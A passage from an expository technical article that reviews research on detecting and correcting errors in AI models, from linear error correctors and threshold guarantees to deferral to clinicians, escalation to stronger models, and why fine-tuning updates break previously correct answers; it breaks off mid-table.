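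These dimensions are the independent directions that the data fill, which can be far fewer than the values a model computes. A hidden state may have thousands of coordinates that mostly move together. Even in a high-dimensional space, the data must not be too concentrated. Gorban and colleagues show that, for the simplest rule, each correct case creates a ball-shaped zone in which an error could not be separated from it. If the data lie in a ball of radius 1, that zone has a radius of at most one half, so in 50 dimensions it takes up less than a quadrillionth of the volume. Such a small zone matters only if the data pile up inside it. The theorems therefore assume that no region of tiny volume has a high probability. The normal distribution and many others meet this condition.

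Real data may well violate this assumption. Gorban and colleagues drop it in their 2021 paper because the world consists of distinct things, and the data about them can form many tight clusters. A boundary that cuts off an error inside a tight cluster may also cut off many correct cases in that cluster. In 2018, Gorban and colleagues advised finding the clusters first, building a classifier that assigns new cases to them, and then fitting a separate linear rule within each one.

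Using one rule for several unrelated errors also weakens the protection. The boundary has to move closer to the center to include them all, and its distance from the center shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ errors. For ten errors in 50 dimensions, at right angles to one another and at least 0.8 from the center, Gorban and Tyukin's formula implies that at most 18% of the correct cases fall on the wrong side. In 2,000 dimensions the share is negligible again. Similar errors avoid much of this problem, so engineers do better to group them by similarity and give each group its own rule.

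### The pedestrian-detection test

Gorban and colleagues tried the method on a convolutional network they had trained to find pedestrians in images. They corrected only false alarms, where the network detected a pedestrian but there was none. The corrector read 4,096 values from one of the network's last layers and could only cancel detections.

The researchers first tried to separate 25 false alarms, one at a time, from 114,000 training images of pedestrians. A rule that assumed evenly spread data isolated each false alarm but also canceled an average of 2.1% of the correct detections, or about 2,400. Fisher's discriminant, which accounts for the uneven spread, canceled none. The researchers then tried to remove 25 false alarms together with a single Fisher rule. The rule failed to separate them perfectly when it used only the 50 directions in which the data varied most, but succeeded without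 losing any correct detections once it used more than 87.

Those losses were measured on the same correct detections that the researchers had used to build the rules. They also tested the corrector on video, this time with a support vector machine, which finds its linear boundary by an iterative search. The results for two standard test videos were:

| Video | Correct detections, before | Correct detections, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
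|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 490 | 489 | 31 | 0 |
| ETH Linthescher | 4,288 | 4,170 | 9 | 0 |

The veto did almost no harm on the first video. On the second, it canceled 118 correct detections to remove nine false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least 13 times as harmful as a missed pedestrian. The researchers trained a separate rule for each video, so the zeros in the last column don't show how many false alarms a rule would catch in footage it wasn't trained on.

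A third video, filmed in Nottingham, gave some evidence on that point. Fisher rules built on a few of the network's 189 false alarms removed considerably more than those few, so the false alarms must have resembled one another. The support vector machine removed 13 false alarms without losing a correct detection. Both methods lost more correct detections as the researchers included more false alarms, as the theory predicts for a single rule.

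### A guarantee without high dimensions

An operator can rarely check whether a model's hidden states meet the conditions of the separation theorems. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) therefore drops the assumptions about dimension and distribution shape. Its theorem applies to any rule that reduces a case to a single score, and the guarantee comes from the method of choosing the threshold.

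The algorithm sets a separate threshold for each label that the classifier can output. Engineers take labeled examples that were not used to build the classifier and pick out those that it wrongly gave that label. They score these errors with a rule fixed beforehand, where a low score means that the prediction is suspect. Then they choose $\Delta$, the share of these known errors that they want to reject, and set the threshold at the lowest score that achieves it. The corrector then rejects every prediction of that label whose score is at or below the threshold.

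With $\Delta = 0.9$, the corrector rejects at least 90% of the errors in the sample, but the rate on new errors could be lower because the sample may be unrepresentative. A standard result in statistics, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, limits how unrepresentative it is likely to be. For $m$ independent scores, the probability that the observed share below some threshold differs from the true share by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The probability of rejecting a new error is therefore at least

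$$\rho(\Delta, m) = \max_{0<\varepsilon\le\Delta}\,(\Delta - \varepsilon)\left(1 - 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The first factor allows for a sampling error of $\varepsilon$, and the second for the chance that the sampling error is larger than $\varepsilon$. With 100 labeled errors, the best $\varepsilon$ is about 0.15, which gives $0.75 \times 0.978 = 0.73$. With 1,000, it is about 0.054, which gives $0.846 \times 0.995 = 0.84$. With 10,000, the guarantee would rise only to 0.88, and it cannot exceed the design setting of 0.9.

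The second guarantee concerns right answers. If a share $q$ of the $m_+$ labeled correct predictions falls at or below the threshold, the probability that the corrector accepts a new correct prediction is at least

$$1 - \min_{\varepsilon>0}\left(q + \varepsilon + 2e^{-2m_+\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

For example, if 5% of 1,000 correct predictions fall below the threshold, the corrector will accept a new one with probability at least 0.89. Engineers can calculate the first bound before fitting anything, since it depends only on the design setting and the number of labeled errors. For the second, they have to measure $q$, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that $q$ is small. If the score were pure noise, rejecting 90% of the errors would mean rejecting about 90% of the correct predictions too, and the first bound would still hold.

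The example in the paper comes close to this. Tyukin and colleagues built a classifier to sort photographs of broken Roman pottery into five forms, a task with little training data. It was right on only 1,528 of the 3,540 images they used to fit the corrector. The corrector rejected 1,865 of the 2,012 errors (93%), but also 1,022 of the correct predictions (67%). Accuracy on the accepted images rose from 43% to 77%, but the corrector accepted only 18% of the images. This may suit an archaeologist who will look at the rejected pieces anyway, but it does not leave the classifier's skills intact.

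On 887 separate test images, coverage was again 18%, and 69% of the accepted predictions were right. For two of the five forms, the corrector let through a larger share of errors than the theoretical limit, 7 of 12 (58%) against 39% and 11 of 15 (73%) against 46%. The researchers attributed this to the small numbers. Another possible reason is that they had too few images to build the scoring rules and set the thresholds on separate data, as the theorem requires.

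### Setting the threshold by lost answers

An operator whose first concern is to protect right answers can instead start by limiting how many are lost, as Zhang does with the 0.5% limit, and accept whatever catch rate results. Because the veto is a form of selective answering, it can withhold a right answer but cannot replace it with a wrong one. This holds however poor the score is and however many dimensions the data has.

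The lost answers are therefore the right answers whose scores are below the threshold. Raising the threshold only adds to the answers withheld, so neither the number lost nor the number of errors caught can fall. Suppose the three lowest scores among a model's right answers on a calibration set are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.15. Any threshold up to 0.08 loses nothing, one between 0.08 and 0.11 loses one answer, and one between 0.11 and 0.15 loses two. An operator who changes the permitted loss can read the new threshold off the list of right answers' scores. This list requires only questions with known answers and doesn't include the model's errors.

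The strictest choice is a threshold that loses no right answer in the calibration set. This doesn't guarantee zero losses later, but Zhang gives a bound on them. The data come in clusters of related questions, such as several questions about one picture, and the bound applies to clusters because answers within a cluster are likely to succeed or fail together. For each of the $K$ calibration clusters, take the lowest score of any right answer. The zero-loss threshold is at or below the smallest of these $K$ numbers. A new cluster can therefore lose a right answer only if its own lowest score is smaller than all $K$ of them. If the new cluster is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that any ordering of the $K+1$ clusters is equally probable, each has the same chance of containing the lowest score. The probability of a loss in the new cluster is then at most

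$$\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

Zhang had 183 calibration clusters, which gives 1/184, or 0.54%. The clusters contained 2,406 answerable questions, and treating those questions as independent would give a misleadingly low 0.04%.

The 0.54% is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn, and the probability may be higher for a particular set. If the clusters are also independent draws from one distribution, the operator can be 95% confident that the true probability for a new cluster is no more than 1.62%. Over 416 new clusters, the expected number with a loss is at most 2.3, and the chance of at least one can be as high as 69%. The bound requires that nobody used the calibration clusters to build the model or the score. It no longer holds if the questions start to come from a different source or if the operator changes the model or the prompt.

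The guarantee is much weaker if the threshold is allowed to lose any right answers. If it loses up to $r$ right answers in calibration, the same argument limits the probability of a loss in a new cluster to $(r+1)/(K+1)$. Zhang's 0.5% limit allows 12 losses, which gives a bound of 7.1%. This bound is loose, and it doesn't limit the share of answers lost. In Zhang's test, a threshold set to lose right answers on at most 1% of the questions lost them on 1.24%.

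The bound for the zero-loss threshold doesn't limit how many errors the veto misses, so a veto that never withholds an answer satisfies it. A single right answer with an unusually low score can lower the threshold so far that the veto withholds almost nothing. A larger calibration set tightens the bound but is more likely to contain such an answer. Tyukin and colleagues' method instead guarantees the catch rate but doesn't limit how many right answers are withheld. With a single threshold, an operator can fix one of these two rates in advance, and the other depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

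### What a veto gives up

A veto cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. On questions with valid answers, it can only reduce the number of right answers or leave it unchanged, so any drop in accuracy equals the loss rate. In the 1,000-question example, even a perfect veto would leave 800 right answers and 200 abstentions, whereas the fine-tuned model gives 850 right answers. A veto also cannot fix errors of omission. The pedestrian corrector could cancel a false alarm, but it could not restore a pedestrian the network had missed.

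The exception is unanswerable questions, which Zhang's method targets. On these, a veto can turn a wrong output into a right one and can never do worse than the original model. To correct an ordinary error, the system needs a source of better answers, but a source that can overrule the model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

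## What can a system do with a flagged answer?

A flag from a detector does not supply the right answer. The system can withhold the flagged answer, or it can look for a replacement from a person, the previous version of the model, a stronger model, or the same model after some correction. Suppose the detector flags $F$ answers, of which a share $p$ are wrong, and the source of the replacements repairs a share $r$ of the wrong ones and loses a share $l$ of the right ones. The number of right answers then changes by

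$$F\,[\,p\,r-(1-p)\,l\,].$$

In the 1,000-question example, the detector flagged 120 wrong answers and 30 right ones. Replacing all 150 adds right answers as long as $l$, the share of right answers the source loses, is less than four times $r$, the share of wrong answers it repairs. Even a mediocre source can therefore help when the detector rarely flags right answers. If half of the flagged answers were right, $r$ would have to be larger than $l$.

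### Declining, or asking for more

Declining leaves the user with no answer to any of the 150 flagged questions. If a question leaves out something the model needs, the system can ask for it instead. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which deals with clinical language models, separates asking for more information about the patient from deferring the case to a clinician. Asking suits the situation Hendrickx and colleagues describe, where a relevant feature is missing, because a clinician who sees the same incomplete record may have to guess too.

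### Passing the case to a person

A high chance that the model is wrong isn't enough reason to hand a case over, because the person may be even more likely to get it wrong. Research on "learning to defer" therefore trains a rule that compares the two. If only accuracy matters, the ideal rule hands over a case $x$ when

$$P(\text{person right}\mid x) > P(\text{model right}\mid x).$$

People may be better at some types of case and models at others. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis from liver scans, while the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. Dividing the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

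An earlier system, CoDoC, learns when to accept a diagnostic model's output and when to use the normal clinical process. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) compared it with British breast screening, in which two readers examine each mammogram and an arbitration step settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives at the same false-negative rate, with 66% less work for clinicians. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial models. The mammography result came from a de-identified dataset, not from live use, and Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, described the medical settings as hypothetical.

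Newer trials have tested the division of work on women attending screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that, in an analysis of 80,033 participants, AI-supported screening found one more cancer per 1,000 than routine screening did, with 44% less reading work. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the full results confirmed that AI-supported screening found more clinically relevant cancers without a higher rate of false positives.

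A Spanish trial with 31,301 women went further and let the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a human reading them. About two-thirds of the exams needed no radiologist, and the AI-supported method found more cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. A summary by France's Institut national du cancer explains that the AI also assisted the radiologists who read the remaining exams. That help may account for more of the extra cancers than the division of work does. Both trials sorted exams by the estimated risk of cancer, not by the estimated chance that the AI was wrong.

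Outside such trials, researchers usually simulate the human reader, as *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) notes. They reuse decisions that people made without AI and assume people would decide the same way after a model defers to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition.

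Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the predictions. For the others, the system hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which the system would hide the prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
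|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra omissions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of a prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although all of them had confirmed that it wasn't one. The omission rate rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and profession.

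Overall accuracy was 62% with no AI and 55% with hidden predictions. That difference was not statistically significant, but the increase in omissions was. Fatigue may have contributed to that increase, because the cases without AI always came first. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that people will handle deferred cases as well as cases with no AI involved.

### Returning to the previous version

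After an update, the old model is another possible source of answers. It got every lost answer right, so an operator who could identify the affected questions could recover all of those answers by sending the questions to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that would identify them. They studied five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated a sixth, Llama 2 to 3, as a special case because the new model was so much stronger. They tested the models on two sets each of multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks.

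Some signals use one version of the model, such as its confidence or the gap between its two highest-scoring options. Others compare the two versions, such as likelihood drift, which measures how much more probability one version assigns to a given answer than the other does, and token-level KL divergence, which measures how much their predictions for each next token differ. Sheng and Lu first predicted losses from the new model's confidence alone, then checked whether adding another signal improved the AUROC.

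No signal was best on every task. Confidence was hard to beat on multiple-choice questions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Likelihood drift and token-level KL divergence helped most often on programming tasks, and they also helped on the harder MATH problems for three of the five updates. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works well on multiple-choice questions because it measures how certain the model is of a single choice. A program can be fluent, with the model confident throughout, and still fail because of one detail, so they suggest that comparing the whole text adds information. The programming results are noisy because each update lost only 10 to 17 answers on the HumanEval tasks.

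Most of these tests covered only questions that the old model had got right, which an operator can't pick out in live use. On the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on those questions but only 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions, probably because the new model is also unsure about many questions that both versions get wrong. A measure of how much the two versions' option probabilities differed had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on the questions the old model got right, but 0.67 to 0.77 on all questions. Any change to a right answer is a loss, but when nobody knows whether the old answer was right, a change could just as well be a repair.

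Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three cases. Their percentages imply the following counts:

| Update and test | Answers lost in the update | Recovered by going back | New right answers given up | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 45 | 12 | 16 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP (programming) | 26 | 8 | 8 | 0.0 points |
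| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 17 | 5 | 2 | +1.8 points |

The only gain is three more working programs out of 164, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing which ones worked. Plain confidence recovered more of the lost answers in the GSM8K case (18 of 45) but none in the HumanEval case.

The old model is a poor source of replacement answers because the update usually improved on it. On GSM8K, the update to Qwen2.5 fixed about 165 wrong answers and introduced 45 new errors. When exactly one version is right, it is therefore the new one nearly four times out of five. Switching back on flagged answers helps only if the signal selects cases where the old model is right more often than the new one.

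### Sending the question to a stronger model

A system can pass a flagged answer to a stronger model, which is more likely to get it right. In *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Phi-3 Mini, turn word problems into equations for a conventional solver. Their detector applied rules learned from a tenth of the problems. It could flag an answer if the equations were unusually complex, ten attempts disagreed, or the solver found no solution. GPT-4o then received the problem, the flagged equations and a description of what seemed wrong with them.

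On the algebra set DRAW-1K, 31.2% of the flagged answers were right before this step and 80.9% were right after it. GPT-4o repaired 75.7% of the wrong answers and kept 92.5% of the right ones. For every 1,000 flagged answers, this works out as:

| | Right after escalation | Wrong after escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 688 wrong at first | 521 repaired | 167 still wrong |
| 312 right at first | 289 kept | 23 lost |

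There were about 23 repairs for every loss. Some losses were to be expected, since GPT-4o alone gets 8.4% of these problems wrong. The prompt may have caused others, because it stated that the equations were incorrect even when they were right.

The detector limits what escalation can achieve, because errors it misses never reach the stronger model. In their main comparison, which used a different detector setting, Yang and colleagues reported these results for DRAW-1K:

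| System | Problems sent to GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 0% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3 with the real detector | 36% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 91.6% |
| Phi-3 with a perfect detector | 25% | 93.4% |

The perfect detector, which used the answer key, beat GPT-4o alone because it kept Phi-3's right answers to problems that GPT-4o would have got wrong. The real detector fell almost six points short of GPT-4o alone. Escalation therefore makes most sense when an operator can't afford to run the stronger model on every question, or has no model that is consistently better.

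The gain was smaller without a stronger model. When Phi-3 corrected its own flagged answers, its accuracy on DRAW-1K was 78.8%, the same as from a majority vote among its ten attempts. On GSM8K, self-correction reached 66.2%, compared with 60.4% for the vote.

### Correcting a step during reasoning

A model has a better chance of correcting itself if something outside it identifies the faulty step. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check a model's algebra while it is still writing. A program picks out each completed equation and compares the two sides numerically, substituting sample values for any variables. If the two sides differ, the program deletes everything after the faulty step, adds a sentence saying the line is incorrect, and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per question and never supplies the correct step.

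They tested three open models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Attempts interrupted | Gain on flagged attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% | 6.0 points |

The models wrote only 6–7% more text, and accuracy on unflagged attempts stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the interruptions caused the gains. It doesn't separate the benefit of locating the error from that of making the model think again, because no condition interrupted the models at random. However, Elimelech and colleagues cite earlier studies in which asking a model to reconsider without outside feedback failed to improve accuracy or even reduced it.

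These are net gains, so they can include losses. Depending on the model, the checker found a faulty step in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, and 21% to 51% of those became right with checking. Even at the low end of both ranges, about 3.5% of all Qwen3-4B's answers would have changed from wrong to right. Its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, so at least 2% must have changed from right to wrong. Some changes in both directions are random, because the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. But the checker can also interrupt correct work. It tests each equation without its context, so it could reject $\sqrt{x^2+2x+1}=x+1$ in a problem where $x$ is known to be positive. It also can't detect that a model has misread the problem or chosen a method that won't work.

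### Steering the model towards a better answer

*Steering* changes a model's hidden states as it generates text, usually by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) at one layer, and leaves the weights unchanged. If a probe can detect from the hidden states that an answer should be different, pushing the states in that direction seems natural.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen2.5-7B. Of these, 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged only 65 of the hazards, yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

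The best steering method took the average hidden state for the detected hazards, subtracted the average for the missed ones, and added the result to the model's state as it wrote. At the highest strength, this repaired 19 of the 79 misses and lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it repaired 5 and lost 5, while a random vector repaired 7 and lost 7. At half the highest strength, steering produced a net gain of 10 detections and a random vector produced a net loss of 6, so the vector's direction probably matters. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at the highest strength.

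Other methods did worse. Adjusting features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into more interpretable parts, changed no outcomes. Another model, Steerling-8B, has built-in medical concepts that users can adjust. The best setting of the relevant concepts repaired 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 detections. Suppressing random concepts had a similar effect.

Even the result of 19 repairs and 4 losses may be too favorable. The researchers built and tested the vector on the same 144 hazards, and the reported counts don't cover harmless cases. A model that raised the alarm every time would repair all 79 misses and lose no detections, so the counts mean little without the number of new false alarms.

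The scoring also depended on a list of phrases such as "call your doctor". A broader list reduced the misses before steering from 79 to 39, because the model had often recommended action in other words. So some of the 19 repairs may only be changes in wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the narrow list does not bias the comparison because it applies equally with and without steering, but it would if steering makes the model use the listed phrases more often.

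The probe's AUROC has a different problem. The cases came from two sources, and most of the hazards came from one of them:

| Source | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician for the study | 132 | 68 |
| Real patient messages | 12 | 188 |

A classifier that recognized only the source and called every physician-written case hazardous would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe could easily have picked up differences in style between the sources. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the model's earliest layer, where hidden states mostly reflect individual words, so its success is weak evidence that the model had identified which cases were dangerous.

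The source can't explain the whole result, though. Judging by source alone would misclassify 80 cases: the 68 harmless ones written by the physician and the 12 hazardous real messages. The probe's 96% accuracy means it made about 15 errors in total, so it must have classified at least 65 of those 80 correctly. An AUROC within each source would show how much of the 0.982 remains without differences between sources, but Basu and colleagues don't report one.

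If the probe is nearly as accurate as it looks, steering makes poor use of it. The model made 119 errors on the 400 cases, counting misses and false alarms, when scored with the original phrase list. An operator could use the probe's output directly or, as Basu and colleagues suggest, use it to flag cases for human review. Either use would first require testing the probe on a set of real messages containing many more than 12 hazards.

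## Why does retraining break answers that were right?

Unlike a veto, retraining can turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the same weights produce all of a model's answers.

### What one training step does

In fine-tuning, engineers give the model new examples and compute a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the right answers a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows how it would respond to a small change in each weight. Each training step moves the weights $\theta$ a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

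$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}},$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $L_{\text{old}}$ is the loss on a question that the model already answers correctly, the step changes it by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

A training step makes the old answer more probable when the two gradients point in similar directions and less probable when they point in opposing directions. After enough steps that make it less probable, another answer may overtake it. Training does not prevent this, because $L_{\text{old}}$ does not appear in the update rule.

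Experiments support this account. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), researchers trained language models on questions the models had got wrong, then retested them on questions they had got right. Some of the right answers had gradients that opposed those of the new examples. The researchers ranked these answers by the strength of that opposition, and most of the answers that became wrong were in the top third.

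An update is most likely to disturb questions that resemble the new examples. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show why with a layer that multiplies an input $k$ by a weight matrix to get a hidden state. A step on a new question $b$ moves the hidden state of an old question $a$ by

$$-\eta\,(k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b,$$

where $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the new question's loss with respect to its own hidden state. The product $k_b\cdot k_a$ measures how similar the inputs are. If both have length 1 and the product is 0.5, the old question's hidden state moves half as far as the new one's, in the same direction, whether or not that suits the old answer.

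In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of similarity by teaching models invented facts. After a model learned that "Bergadena", a made-up city, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about places with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42", caused almost no such mistakes, even when the model learned a million of them.

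Correcting a model by teaching it facts it lacks can make it forget facts it knew. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it had reliably recalled before. Accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on questions it could already answer, accuracy ended at 96%, so the losses came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

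### Facts that are hidden rather than erased

Cho and colleagues caution that a lost answer may still be stored in the weights. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, on facts about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages. Recall of old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

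The proposed explanation is that early training pushes all the hidden states in a common direction, which favors the new answers over the old ones. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, that push starts to interfere with the new answers too, so further training partly reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the lasting damage.

The old facts did not recover when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common push remained useful for the new answers. Palit and colleagues then subtracted the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, though the model then did somewhat worse on the new ones. Subtracting a random component of the same size made no difference. Most of the losses in this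 model were therefore failures to retrieve a stored fact. The user gets a wrong answer whether a fact is hidden or erased, but a hidden fact should be easier to recover.

### Four tasks in a row

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 2 million parameters on four simple tasks, one after another: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

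In a second run, the model generated examples of the earlier tasks and trained on them alongside each new task. It kept all four skills, so it had enough capacity for them, and the first run must have failed because its loss covered only the current task.

### When a model runs out of room

Some forgetting is unavoidable if the model is nearly full. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most 3 megabytes. Once that space is full, the model can store new information only by overwriting some of what it already holds.

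One experiment used two 6-million-parameter models trained on a mix of English and Spanish text. One had seen 20 tokens per parameter and the other about 17,000, or 100 billion tokens in total. Both were then fine-tuned on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like their original training data. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve only by getting worse at English.

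A related experiment varied the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target for Spanish but forgot a lot. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models forgot less but never reached the target. Among models that started out equally good at predicting text, the larger ones forgot less.

Developers often train small models on a lot of text because small models are cheap to run. Marek and colleagues note that some training runs now use up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But they ran most of their experiments on models with at most 46 million parameters, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and training length instead of measuring it.

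Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that a lack of capacity is not the usual cause of lost answers. If their models had been full, learning a million facts about random identifiers should have displaced old facts too. The two findings are compatible because interference between similar facts can break answers in a model with spare capacity, while capacity limits how well any training method can preserve answers in a full one.

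### Losing answers on the task being improved

The four-task model forgot skills that were missing from its new training data. An update can also make a model fail on examples it used to get right in the task the update is meant to improve, even when the developers train on all the old data again. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* treats this as a separate problem from forgetting.

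One cause is that many different settings of the weights give about the same accuracy but produce errors on different questions. The random starting weights and the order of the examples help determine which setting training reaches. In that paper, researchers retrained two programs that analyze sentence structure, changing only the random seed. For 3.4% of the sentences with one program and 3.7% with the other, the old version was right and the new one was wrong.

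Including the old questions in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will keep answering them correctly either. The loss is an average, so it can fall even when the model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, as long as it improves enough on others. Yan and colleagues found such new errors even among the images they had used for training.

### How many answers an update loses

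Yan and colleagues measured losses on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured them in language models. They updated each model by replacing the underlying model with a newer version and then retraining an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, for each task. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of language understanding. The repaired shares and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

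| Update and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Lost, share of all questions | Repaired, share of all questions | Lost, share of earlier right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again, ImageNet | 69.8% | 69.7% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 9% |
| ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, ImageNet | 69.8% | 74.2% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 7% |
| Twice the data, trained from scratch, ImageNet | 71.4% | 76.4% | 4.0% | 8.9% | 6% |
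| Twice the data, fine-tuned from old weights, ImageNet | 71.4% | 75.1% | 3.3% | 6.9% | 5% |
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 14% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 11.3% | 4% |
| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 17.1% | 35% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 24.0% | 20% |

The update to Llama 2 left accuracy on HellaSwag almost unchanged, but one in seven of the previously right answers became wrong. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by almost nine percentage points, but more than a third of the previously right answers became wrong.

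Large improvements in accuracy generally broke fewer answers that had been right, but even a very large one broke some. When Yan and colleagues compared AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, the newer network got 3% of the images wrong that AlexNet had got right.

Fine-tuning from the old weights broke fewer right answers than training from scratch (3.3% against 4.0%), but it also fixed fewer wrong ones. Both methods fixed a little over two answers for every one they broke, so this comparison is only weak evidence that starting from the old weights protects right answers.

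An update that makes the task harder can do much worse. Yan and colleagues took a classifier that recognized 500 kinds of object and fine-tuned it to recognize 1,000. On images of the original 500 kinds, the update changed 8.0% of the answers from right to wrong and corrected only about 2%.

### A map of post-training

Language-model developers usually *pretrain* a model on a huge body of general text, then *post-train* it in several stages that teach it to follow instructions, reason at length or specialize. Harmon and colleagues compared models before and after such stages in almost 30 cases, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

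Guessing complicates these comparisons. A model may guess right before an update and wrong after it, which looks like a loss even though it never knew the answer. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{pre}}$ before the update and $a_{\text{post}}$ after it, they estimate the share of questions lost by chance as

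$$\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),$$

and subtract this from the measured losses. Suppose a model is 70% accurate before and after an update on questions with four options. Random guesses are wrong three times for every time they are right, so 30% wrong answers imply another 10% that were lucky. The correction assumes that 30% of the lucky answers become wrong, which is 3% of all questions.

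That correction is probably too small. The 30% is the new model's average error rate, but lucky guesses occur on questions the old model didn't know the answer to. If the new model is still guessing on all of them, it will get three-quarters wrong, which is 7.5% of all questions. The corrected figures may therefore still include many chance losses. They may also include about as many chance repairs, so the difference between the two columns below is more reliable than either column. All the models have about 7 billion parameters, and the figures are corrected shares of all questions.

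| Training stage | Resulting model | Lost | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
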